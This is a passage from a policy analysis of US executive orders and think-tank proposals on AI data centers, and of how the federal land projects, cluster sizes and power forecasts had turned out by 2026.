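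Conditions also take time to write and enforce, and the administration prioritized speed. In the Action Plan, it promised to remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from the chip factory subsidies that Fist and Datta had used as a model for their bargain. The plan doesn't specify those requirements, so they may not include the safeguards against expansion in China.

But the same plan recommends conditions on other federal spending. Agencies would limit AI funding for states whose AI laws might make the money less effective, and the government would buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". The administration was willing to use federal money as leverage, so the lack of security conditions on data centers was a choice about priorities. That choice fits the AI Now Institute's complaint that the industry's public support was coming with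 fewer and fewer obligations.

A better objection is that nobody knew exactly what to require. A rule based on existing standards would have cost companies money without stopping the attackers who worried Fist and Datta most, and a rule demanding SL4 would have required something no company had built. On that view, it makes sense to write the standards first, as the Action Plan proposes for government data centers, and make them compulsory later. But large clusters will already have been built by then, and changing a building's layout or replacing thousands of chips that lack the right protections is much harder than updating software and staff rules.

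### Do the orders mention AGI?

Neither order mentioned AGI or forecast when AI would reach any particular level of ability. Biden's order came closest when it referred to "powerful future systems" and directed agencies to evaluate the risks of what future models might be able to do.

Biden wrote that the United States had to build on the "time frame needed" to stay ahead of competitors already racing to lead in AI, but he didn't explain why that meant 2027. The date is the same as Aschenbrenner's for AGI, but it also fits an ordinary projection of computing growth. The order tells the Interior Department to favor power sites near transmission lines with at least a gigawatt of spare capacity, which is the best clue to how large Biden's staff expected the data centers to be. RAND forecast the same month that one training run could need a gigawatt at a single location by 2028. A government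 that accepted that forecast and was preparing for it would have chosen a date around 2027.

Biden's order also asked for a list of sites where new nuclear power could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035. This suggests he didn't believe everything would be decided by 2027. Like Fist and Datta's interest in small reactors, the request makes most sense if he expected demand to keep growing for a long time, though it could also have been a precaution.

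Trump's order sets deadlines of 10, 30 and 180 days for officials but no date for building anything. It justifies the buildout on grounds of national security, prosperity and scientific leadership. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race and predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". It doesn't say when they will come, and its infrastructure chapter is based on the need for more electricity and faster permits. By the rule used to group the think-tank papers, Trump's order belongs with those that had no deadline. Biden's order fits none of the groups, because it set firm dates without deriving them from either AGI or a trend.

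## Whether the papers influenced the orders

An order can resemble a think tank's paper because officials read the paper, because both drew on the same source, or because the idea was already common in Washington. The most likely case of influence is the central deal in Biden's January 2025 order, which offered companies federal land if they protected their AI models. The Institute for Progress had suggested a similar deal about three months earlier. The institute's influence on Trump's July order is harder to find because he left out its most distinctive proposals.

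Three tests help show whether a paper influenced an order or only resembles it. The paper must have come out first, it should share a detail with the order that others had not already proposed, and someone involved should say that it mattered. The first test is the most reliable, because a paper published after an order can't have shaped it. Testimony is weaker evidence, because think tanks benefit from claiming credit and officials have reasons not to give it.

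### The White House meeting of September 2024

The Biden administration was already working on AI data centers when Fist and Datta first proposed special compute zones. On September 12, 2024, senior officials, including the chief of staff and the national security adviser, met industry leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House (2024) listed 12 industry participants. None came from a Washington think tank, and the only research body represented was EPRI, the power industry's institute.

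After the meeting, the administration announced several steps:

- A Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure, led by the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the deputy chief of staff's office, would coordinate the agencies and have each name a single contact for data centers.
- The Permitting Council would set timelines for federal decisions and pay agencies to speed up reviews of clean energy projects that supplied data centers.
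- The Energy Department would form a team to help developers use its loans, grants and tax credits, and would keep sharing advice on reusing closed coal sites.
- The Army Corps of Engineers would identify nationwide permits that could speed up construction.

Fist and Datta acknowledged the meeting in their October paper and wrote that "some moves like this are already under consideration." They cite an announcement dated October 15, so the paper came out at least 33 days after the meeting and at most 91 days before Biden signed his order.

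That left time for the idea to reach the people drafting the order. The task force was consulting outsiders, and on October 29 it met power companies, grid operators, software companies and nongovernmental organizations, according to the White House (2024). The meeting was about software for connecting clean energy to the grid, not security or federal land.

### Which details were new

The table traces each idea to the earliest of the White House, company and institute documents that contains it.

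| Idea | Earliest source | Where it reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff or contacts in each agency | White House, September 2024 | January order |
| Reuse of coal sites | White House, September 2024 | Both orders, in different forms |
| Army nationwide permits for data centers | White House, September 2024 | July order |
| Faster reviews through the Permitting Council | White House, September 2024, for clean energy | July order, for a wider range of projects |
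| Clusters of 5 gigawatts | Press reports of company plans, March 2024 | Neither order |
| Federal help in return for model security | Institute for Progress, October 2024 | January order |
| AI infrastructure czar | Institute for Progress, early 2025 | Neither order |

Most of the similarities between the institute's plan and the orders therefore come from an earlier source inside the government. Two parts of Trump's July order, on Army permits and the Permitting Council, continue work that Biden's staff had announced ten months earlier.

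Security is the exception. None of the steps announced in September required companies to protect their models. A month later, Fist and Datta suggested that the government tie faster permits and shared financing to "minimum security requirements", and in January Biden included security terms in his leases.

The dates are consistent with influence, but officials could have reached the idea by other routes. The CHIPS Act's conditions on subsidies and RAND's study of AI model security both came earlier. The National Security Council also helped lead the task force, and its staff would probably have worried about Chinese hackers without a think tank's prompting. The October paper gave drafters little to copy. Fist and Datta described the zones in two sentences of their conclusion and promised a full plan "for the next administration".

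The institute published its full plan, the playbook, after Biden's order, so the plan could only have shaped later policy. Fist and Datta wrote in it that "parts of this agenda have already begun" and listed what they thought Biden had left out.

### What OpenAI had already asked for

Companies had brought officials some of the same ideas before the institute did. After the September meeting, OpenAI gave the administration a document on the benefits of building 5-gigawatt data centers in several states. The Irish Times' *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* (2024) reported that the company presented the sites as necessary for building more advanced models and competing with China. The article appeared on September 25, at least 20 days before Fist and Datta's paper. White House officials considering 5-gigawatt sites that autumn had probably heard the number from OpenAI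 first.

Fist and Datta probably didn't take the number from this document, which was unpublished until OpenAI attached it to a letter to a Commerce Department agency. They cited earlier press reports about the supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering. Both figures therefore come from OpenAI's plans, so their agreement is weak evidence that 5 gigawatts is the right size.

Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc* reported that OpenAI expected a 5-gigawatt site to hold two million GPUs. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, about what a server built around Nvidia's B200 would need for each chip, and half of what Fist and Datta's figures imply. By OpenAI's estimate, a cluster of a million chips would need only 2.5 gigawatts and would be too small for a special compute zone.

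Other companies could also reach the administration. In its 2024 client note *Biden Administration AI Data Center Push*, the law firm Gibson Dunn offered to help clients "share their insights with the Administration". Faster permits would have been a priority for most of them. The White House's January 2025 summary, *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting*, describes the task force as following a meeting with "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. This is some of the best official evidence about the origin of Biden's policy, and it suggests that the policy began with industry.

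### What the institutes asked of Trump

Trump's July order came after detailed requests from two think tanks that had promoted special compute zones. Both responded, within a day of each other, when the White House collected ideas for its AI Action Plan in March 2025.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed that Trump replace Biden's order with a similar one that dropped the clean-power rule and created special compute zones on federal land. It also called for new exclusions from environmental review, priority for data center equipment under the Defense Production Act, and a "Data Center Czar". The Institute for Progress (2025) proposed much the same, but with federal help conditional on security.

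Trump granted the requests about Biden's order, clean power and exclusions, but not those about zones, emergency powers or a czar. He had the most reason to grant the first group even without the papers. He had declared an energy emergency in January, before either institute filed, and many in his party had wanted shorter environmental reviews for years.

Trump plausibly rejected the czar for a reason unrelated to data centers. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, from the interview newsletter Statecraft, the interviewer recalled that Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, opposed having "free-floating 'czars'" in the White House. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, agreed that the president preferred to work through Cabinet secretaries. At least three institute documents called for a czar but did not overcome that preference.

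The closest match on a distinctive point is in the Action Plan rather than the order. Both institutes asked for highly secure data centers for defense, and the plan included strict standards for data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies. The requests came first and were fairly specific, but defense officials have their own reasons to protect computers that handle secrets.

#### AGI in the Foundation's filing

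The Foundation for American Innovation's filing to the administration also cited forecasts that weaker forms of AGI, able to replace much of the work people do at a computer, could emerge as early as 2026. Stronger forms, including robots that could assemble a car from written instructions, would follow in 2030. The filing listed AGI as one of three reasons for urgency, along with competition from China and the difficulty of building in the United States. If the filing is counted with the seven institute papers, two of the eight used a dated AGI forecast as a reason to act.

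The infrastructure section of the filing relies mostly on the other two reasons. It points out that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while American electricity output had barely grown since 2008. Trump could have accepted all of its energy proposals even if he doubted that AGI was near.

### What the people involved have said

#### Biden's advisers

In his March 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Tim Fist said that the institute's central idea of combining faster permits with security requirements "features very prominently" in Biden's order. He then explained how the institute's recommendations went further. His remarks confirm the resemblance, but he didn't claim credit for the order or say that anyone in the White House had used his paper.

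On the same day, the journalist Ezra Klein released an interview with Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser for AI, who had attended the September meeting. The title, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), suggests more certainty than Buchanan expressed in the passage on the administration's preparations. He said they were "building a foundation for something that was coming" after their time in office, as excerpted in the forum post *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Klein supplied the estimate of two to three years.

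Buchanan's remark makes it more likely that a belief in powerful AI motivated Biden's 2027 deadline, even though the order contains no AGI forecast. The remark also makes the institutes less likely to have influenced that belief. Fist and Datta hadn't forecast AGI in October, so they were a poor source for it, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were meeting Buchanan and his colleagues in person. However, Buchanan made the remark after Biden left office, when Biden's former advisers had an interest in appearing farsighted.

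#### The author of the Action Plan

Ball spent four months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and said he "personally held the pen" for most of the drafting of the Action Plan. In *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that about 10,000 people and organizations had responded to the request for ideas. He read many of the responses and met hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand.

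With that many responses, a short filing had to compete for attention. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 800 hours, or about 21 working weeks, which is longer than Ball was in the job. He may have read more carefully the responses from institutes he already knew, but he didn't single any out.

Ball also said he showed most agencies only the parts of the plan that concerned them, because he feared that wider review would block good ideas. The executive orders that Trump signed with the plan went through the usual process, in which every affected agency can comment. An adviser could therefore put a think tank's idea in the plan more easily than in a binding order, which may help explain why the plan addresses military data center security and the order does not.

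#### Moves between think tanks and government

Ball's career shows how ideas can reach government without a formal submission. He came to the White House from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, and left to become a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said Ball had already been a fellow there before he entered government. Ball advised future officials to work out their policy ideas beforehand, because they would have no time to do so in office. If that is typical, the papers and conversations that shape policy are mostly the ones officials encountered before they were appointed.

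This still doesn't tie a particular provision to a particular paper. Ball told the Statecraft interviewer, who works at the Institute for Progress, that he had sought advice from "people like you", but he was describing how he learned to be effective in government. The two had also played on the same trivia team. Social ties make influence easier, but they also make it hard to tell who persuaded whom.

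Saif Khan advised the Biden administration on technology before he became a fellow at the Institute for Progress, according to *Trump's AI order is a blow against laissez-faire* (2026). He may have brought ideas from government into the institute's later work, but his move alone can't explain how an idea from the institute entered Biden's order.

#### Credit claimed and credit withheld

The lack of credit in an order proves little about what influenced it. Khan judged one of Trump's 2026 orders, on testing AI models before release, to be functionally identical to Biden's approach, although Trump criticized that approach at the top of the order. A president who borrows from a rival is unlikely to acknowledge it. Institutes may not get credit either. The Institute for Progress agreed in its March 2025 filing that the government could reuse its text "without attribution".

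Public claims about influence are also hard to use as evidence. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, Kratsios, who was Ball's superior, traced the plan to Trump's first term and his 2019 order on AI. The Foundation for American Innovation said in its *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* that its scholars had "helped shape federal law, executive orders, and state legislation", but did not name any of these measures in that sentence. Kratsios and the foundation each had reason to prefer their own account.

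### What funding can and can't show

Critics of the AI industry see its money as a simpler explanation for the policies than any paper. A clear example for them is CSIS's two papers on electricity, which OpenAI helped fund. The papers came out too late to influence Biden's order but early enough to influence Trump's.

CSIS's funding doesn't show what its researchers believed about AGI. OpenAI says it aims to build AI as intelligent as people, and Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*, connected that aim with its request for government help. But CSIS made its case without mentioning AGI. A sponsor that expects AGI can gain from research that argues for power plants on ordinary grounds, because it can also persuade officials who think AGI is far off.

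OpenAI could reach the White House without CSIS. Altman had met with the energy and commerce secretaries six months before the papers appeared. CSIS could add an argument that didn't come directly from the company. That would matter most to officials who already favored the policy and needed a respectable source to cite, and it would leave little trace in the wording of an order.

### Records that would settle it

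Dated drafts of Biden's order would be the most useful evidence. If security terms were already in a draft before mid-October 2024, Fist and Datta's paper can't have been their source. If the terms first appeared in November, after someone on the task force had circulated the paper, the case for influence would be strong. The task force's calendars and the documents it received would show whether anyone from the institute met the drafters.

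For the July documents, researchers could start with the roughly 10,000 responses to the White House request. If hundreds of companies and trade groups asked for new categorical exclusions, one more request from a think tank probably made little difference. The institutes would have a much stronger claim to have influenced the Action Plan's section on military data centers if few other organizations asked for facilities that could withstand the best foreign hackers. Agency comments on the permitting order would show whether officials considered special compute zones and security conditions before leaving them out, and who argued against them.

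## What was built by 2026 and how the forecasts fared

Federal agencies spent 2025 and 2026 offering land for AI data centers, while companies built the largest ones elsewhere. Biden had wanted his sites running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The Energy Department now expects construction at Paducah, Kentucky, one of its biggest projects, to end in 2031. On private land, clusters grew about as fast as the blueprints had predicted.

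### The federal sites

In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 of its sites as possible homes for AI data centers. It then selected four: Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah and the Idaho National Laboratory. By December 2026 it had chosen developers for two.

The Paducah project is the more advanced. The department asked for offers in November 2025 and selected Brookfield, an investment firm, in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The energy company NextEra would build 2 gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for a 1.8-gigawatt campus. The partners gave a completion date of 2032, later than the department's, in a statement quoted in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. They also claimed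 up to 4.6 gigawatts of "dedicated generation", but that total includes the batteries, which only store electricity. The gas plants alone would exceed the campus's full demand by about 11 percent. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) reported that Brookfield was still talking to possible tenants and that state regulators had not yet approved the power agreement.

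At Savannah River, the department's nuclear weapons agency picked the engineering contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center. The data center would have about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power. The selection was not a final award, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*.

The other two sites have stalled. The department asked for proposals for two parcels at Oak Ridge in October 2025. It received some, but a spokesman told Pounds (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*) that the department was turning them down for now. No data center developer seems to have emerged for Idaho. The state was negotiating to host one of the department's planned nuclear campuses, which might include data centers, but Boise State Public Radio reported in *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee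 chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) that three other states had moved ahead.

The largest federal project is at a fifth site, the former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. In March 2026 the department announced a partnership there with the utility American Electric Power and a consortium led by the Japanese company SoftBank. The partners planned a 10-gigawatt data center and 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, which Japan would finance under a trade agreement. In late August the department was still working to complete the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.

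Portsmouth resembles a special compute zone in some respects. It is on federal land, would run mostly on gas, and would be twice the minimum size that Fist and Datta proposed. But they also wanted companies to protect their models from theft in return for federal help. The Energy Department modeled the Paducah project on Portsmouth. Its announcement links Paducah to the pledge Trump sought from companies to pay for their own power, but doesn't mention protecting models from theft.

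The program was also slower than Biden's schedule, which called for agencies to choose developers by June 30, 2025. The choices at Savannah River and Paducah came more than a year later. This comparison isn't entirely fair to Trump's officials, because Biden's dates were only targets and nobody knows whether his agencies would have met them. Bidding and selection took ten months at Savannah River and eight at Paducah. By comparison, OpenAI took thirteen months to get power to the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas.

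#### Military bases

The military could have a data center running sooner. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne to build on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for everything, including eventual removal. MeriTalk's *Army Reaches Conditional Deal for Hyperscaled Data Centers* gave fiscal 2027 as the target for first operation at Fort Bliss and fiscal 2029 for Dugway. If the Fort Bliss data center meets that target, it will be running by the end of September 2027, three months before Biden's deadline.

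These projects may be small by the blueprints' standards. 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power") cites a Financial Times report that each would cost about $2 billion. At EPRI's price of $37 billion a gigawatt, that would buy about 54 megawatts. If the $2 billion excludes the computers, it would cover about 120 megawatts at the rate Brookfield expects to spend on construction and power, about $30 billion for 1.8 gigawatts. xAI's first Colossus cluster, which trained Grok 3, had a capacity of about 150 megawatts.

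In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases and changed its terms. It would accept proposals for power plants, with or without data centers, but not for data centers alone. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) described this as a shift from data centers with some energy attached to energy projects that might include a data center. Companies have until January 18, 2027, to bid. The Army's first preference is for buildings secure enough for classified work. Of these land offers, this comes closest to the institute's security bargain, but it protects only the military's own data, and only in buildings that companies design for that purpose.

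The Army's new emphasis fits the findings in RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*. RAND examined 31 possible sites, most of them military or Energy Department land, and concluded that nearly all lacked enough existing generation for a gigawatt data center. New energy infrastructure at that scale would cost about as much as building the data center. RAND recommended planning the energy supply and the buildings together before awarding a lease.

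Site selection may also have been part of the problem. RAND's earlier rating of sites by their power prospects ranked Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus as the best Energy Department locations. Neither was among the four sites the department chose, though the rating came out in March 2026, too late to affect that choice.

Federal land is therefore a weaker tool than Fist and Datta suggested. It can free a company from some local rules, but it rarely comes with electricity. Federal land is even less useful to someone who expected AGI in 2027, because a campus that opens in 2031 would miss the decisive period. CSIS was more accurate in warning that federal land would help only where a site could get power quickly.

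### How large the clusters became

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 megawatts. The first Colossus had been the largest in March 2025, at 300 megawatts, so the power capacity of the largest site roughly tripled in 18 months. It doubled about every 11 months, slightly faster than the 13 months Pilz and his colleagues had measured for earlier systems.

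The table compares Colossus 2 with some of the largest planned sites. Details for the Louisiana campus come from EPRI, and those for Abu Dhabi come from Egan.

| Site | Company | Power | Status | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI | 0.95 GW | Operating, September 2026 | Private |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1.2 GW planned | Over 0.2 GW running by December 2025 | Private |
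| Louisiana campus | Meta | Over 2 GW planned | In development in August 2025 | Private |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW planned | Negotiating a lease in July 2026 | Federal |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW planned | Completing a lease in August 2026 | Federal |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank consortium | 10 GW planned | Completing a lease in August 2026 | Federal |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Several | 5 GW planned | Agreed in May 2025 | Foreign |

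Fist and Datta's forecast of 5 gigawatts was about 50 times the power of the largest cluster in early 2025, but only about five times that of the largest in September 2026. To reach 5 gigawatts by the start of 2030, the largest cluster's power would have to double every 17 months. That is slower than it has been growing, so their forecast looks reasonable and perhaps cautious. Anthropic had expected leading companies to need 5-gigawatt data centers for training as early as 2028. That would require the largest cluster's power to keep doubling every 11 months, as it did from one Colossus to the next.

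Colossus 2 is one company's site, and a trend based on two data centers can change quickly. A site's total power also isn't the same as the power used for one training run, because a company can use part of the site to serve customers.

Fist and Datta paired 5 gigawatts with a million chips, or 5 kilowatts a chip, and data from the newer sites also suggest that this is too much power for that many chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that Abilene had about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and more than 200 megawatts of capacity in December 2025, or about 2 kilowatts a chip. OpenAI's full plan for the site, as EPRI described it, allowed 3 kilowatts each for 400,000 chips. Both figures are close to the 2.5 kilowatts in OpenAI's 2024 proposal. At 2 to 3 kilowatts a chip, a 5-gigawatt cluster would hold between 1.7 million and 2.5 million chips. The power forecast can still come true,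 but the cluster would have about twice as many chips as Fist and Datta described.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that the largest cluster would draw 1 gigawatt in 2026 was almost exactly right. His forecast of 10 gigawatts in 2028 is much harder to meet, because the largest cluster's power draw would have to double about every eight months. He also seems to have underestimated the cost of power plants. He thought 100 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $100 billion, but the Japanese financing for Portsmouth is $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts, about 3.6 times as much per gigawatt.

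His accurate power forecast gives little support to his AGI date, because someone who expected no AGI before 2050 could have predicted a cluster of the same size by extending the same trend. RAND extended that trend to forecast that a single location could need 1 gigawatt by 2028. If anything, RAND's figure was too low, since xAI had nearly reached it by September 2026.

The growth in cluster size supports the argument from computing trends more than any other, but it also weakens the argument for zones, because companies reached a gigawatt on private land without a federal bargain or the security duties attached to it. The next step could be different, since the two largest plans in the table are on federal and foreign land, although EPRI also counted private projects planned at up to 5 gigawatts.

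### Total power against RAND's path

RAND's forecast of total demand is harder to judge because almost every published number measures something slightly different. RAND projected that worldwide capacity for AI alone would grow from about 21 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 68 at the end of 2027. Electricity statistics usually cover all data centers in one country and record the energy they use rather than their capacity. EPRI points out that a data center with a peak capacity of 100 megawatts is unlikely to draw that much around the clock.

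The closest comparison is EPRI and Epoch AI's estimate that American AI data centers had about 5 gigawatts of capacity in August 2025. They assumed that the United States had half the world's total, which implies 10 gigawatts worldwide. RAND's projected path had reached 16 or 17 gigawatts by then. If the American share was nearer three-quarters, as other studies suggest, the world had only about 7 gigawatts. At RAND's growth rate, these worldwide totals are 10 to 18 months behind its path. Some of the difference may come from which chips each group counted and how much power it allowed for cooling.

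Spending fits RAND's path better. EPRI thought 2025's spending would buy 10 gigawatts, the same amount RAND expected data centers to add that year. RAND's path requires about 17 more gigawatts in 2026. The biggest American technology companies planned to spend $670 billion that year, which would buy 18 gigawatts at EPRI's price but only 12 at Paducah's price of about $56 billion a gigawatt. Some of the money also goes to ordinary cloud computing, and companies may pay for chips months before they can switch them on.

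RAND's forecast of 68 gigawatts requires another 30 gigawatts in 2027. At EPRI's price per gigawatt, that would cost about $1.1 trillion, two-thirds more than the planned spending for 2026. Whether AI companies reach 68 gigawatts therefore depends more on investors' confidence than on what has been built so far.

More recent forecasts for the United States are lower than CSIS's longest scenario, in which AI alone would add about 80 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030. In April 2026 BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expected data centers of every kind to add 106 gigawatts by 2035 (Bloomberg, *Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power*, 2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* cites a projection of 400 to 600 terawatt-hours a year for all US data centers by 2030. Running at 80 percent load, CSIS's 84 gigawatts would use nearly 590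 terawatt-hours a year, which leaves almost nothing for data centers that don't run AI, even at the top of that range.

Even the low forecasts imply growth that the grid would struggle to serve, so the basic argument from electricity demand holds under all of them. The choice of forecast does affect how much to build. A utility that planned for CSIS's 2030 total would have years of surplus if demand grew at BloombergNEF's pace.

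### Did training move abroad?

Fist and Datta warned that the United States might be unable to power most new training, and RAND warned that companies short of power might build abroad. So far, most of the computing has stayed in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the country had around 75 percent of high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union had less than 5 percent. They also estimated that all of Europe's major known AI data centers combined had less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

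They explained the American lead mainly by speed. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, models the lifetime value of an imaginary 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion. The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

- **A one-year delay** would reduce the value by about $550 million.
- **Doubling the price of electricity** would reduce it by $441 million.
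- **Losing typical state tax breaks** would reduce it by $338 million.
- **Moderate tariffs on servers** would reduce it by $172 million.

This supports Fist and Datta's argument that companies will pay well above the usual price for power they can get quickly. The model's estimates for individual countries are less certain, because they rely mostly on public data and many assumptions. A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train leading models, and many companies would use one for inference.

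By the same study's estimates, a major project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The American figure mostly reflects places such as Texas. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. So the warnings were premature, but could still come true if opposition or grid delays slow American projects by a year.

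The think tanks behind the blueprints most feared losing training to the Gulf, and Washington helped some of the work to go there. Egan described a May 2025 agreement under which the Emirates would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and the United States would allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At 2 to 3 kilowatts a chip, each year's delivery would use 1 to 1.5 gigawatts, so the campus would take between three and five years to fill. Its growth therefore depends on American export policy, which is some protection against the Emirates overtaking the United States. Egan supported such partnerships if they came with safeguards and the most advanced training stayed in the United States and its closest allies. The parties were still working out the security measures when she wrote.

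War has since made the region less attractive. Iran's military publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's planned data center in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a short conflict, causing six months of delay and higher building and insurance costs, would put returns in the Emirates 1.7 percent below those in the United States. A longer conflict would put returns 7.8 percent below and drop the country to sixth place. The researchers called these estimates highly uncertain.

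Iran's threats matter more to Aschenbrenner's argument than the percentages do. He worried mostly about what a host government might do, and the threats add the danger that a third country could attack the sites. They don't strengthen his case for haste, because most of the computing stayed in America without the emergency measures he wanted. Fist and Datta's argument from computing trends needs a smaller correction. Their comparison of global demand with American supply made an exodus of computing look more likely than it was, but Carnegie's findings support their emphasis on speed.

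### What held construction back

The blueprints usually cited several obstacles, and Trump's July 2025 order dealt mostly with one of them, permits. RAND's June 2026 study allows a rough comparison of the obstacles. Its researchers narrowed 66 barriers to the 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030, grouped them, and estimated the generating capacity that reform could make available by then.

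| Reform | Example | Capacity gained by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster grid connection | Letting new plants share an existing plant's connection | 65–130 GW |
| Backup and on-site generation | Letting data centers' generators support the grid in emergencies | 11–106 GW |
| Faster permits | One environmental review for many similar projects | 16–54 GW |
| Better use of existing lines | Adjusting a line's limit to the weather | 0–7 GW or more |

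Even the highest estimate for permits is below the lowest for grid connection. On these figures, Trump's order addressed a real but secondary problem, though his AI Action Plan also proposed to explore measures like the other three. The ranges are wide, especially for backup generation. RAND gives a combined total of 92 to 297 gigawatts, which is the sum of the four rows. Adding them seems inconsistent with its own finding that the barriers are connected, so that faster permits would achieve little while the connection queue stayed long.

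The study leaves out obstacles that reform can't remove quickly. None of its four groups covers the supply of gas turbines, so it can't show whether turbines matter less than grid connections. BloombergNEF's analysts thought turbine supply was a serious problem. Many data centers were turning to gas, and turbine prices were rising as manufacturers fell behind. Wind, solar and batteries were faster to build, but they faced tariffs, lost tax incentives, permits and long waits to connect. *Permitting Delays Could Drive Up PJM Power Costs by $100 Billion* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports on modeling that combined permit and grid-connection delays over 20 years, so the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

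#### How companies got around the grid

A company can build a data center and still be unable to use it because it has no grid connection. The White House reported in January 2025 that projects completed in 2023 had taken a median of five years to connect. The Foundation for American Innovation put the wait for a connection at four to five years, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the data center. It attributed most of the delay to permits, procedures and planning, and little to technical causes.

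Clusters nevertheless grew at record speed because some companies, instead of waiting for the grid, put gas turbines on their own sites or found places where power was already available. Carnegie's 24-month estimate for the United States includes such projects, which is why it is much shorter than the usual wait for a grid connection. According to the University of Houston's *Growing the US Electricity System*, utilities increasingly require the largest users to bring their own power or a firm supply contract before connecting them.

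If more data centers supply their own power, the shortage moves from the grid to the factories that make turbines. Fist and Datta's most direct proposal for addressing this was to use priority orders under the Defense Production Act, but Trump didn't adopt it.

Chips seem to have been a smaller constraint than electricity. A Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie researchers that "power rules everything right now", and that anyone with power for a GPU would find demand whatever it cost. They also warned that chips could end up in warehouses if companies committed to deliveries before their power was ready. These remarks describe what developers wanted in early 2026, not how many chips were available, so they don't rule out a shortage in the larger buildout RAND expected for 2027.

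#### Local opposition

Local opposition to data centers grew quickly while the federal program was choosing sites. In August 2026, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, according to a University of Pennsylvania survey described by Cook (2026) in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. Opposition had risen by 12 percent in roughly four months and was strongest among people under 30. The promised local benefits can look modest, since the Energy Department expects the $100 billion Paducah project to create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones.

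The evidence that opposition has stopped federal projects is thin. Both counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoriums, but these don't apply in the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules. The only reason the department's spokesman gave for turning down the proposals there was that the department was concentrating on other sites.

Opposition could still matter more as projects grow. In a RAND exercise, 14 participants from government and industry worked through a dispute over an imaginary data center that federal officials had already approved. They found that local opposition, lawsuits and disagreements over infrastructure could combine into a political and security crisis that threatened the project. The exercise doesn't show how likely that is. But federal approval was supposed to be one of the main attractions of building on federal land, and a company that still had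 to win local support and find its own gigawatt of power would have less reason to build there.
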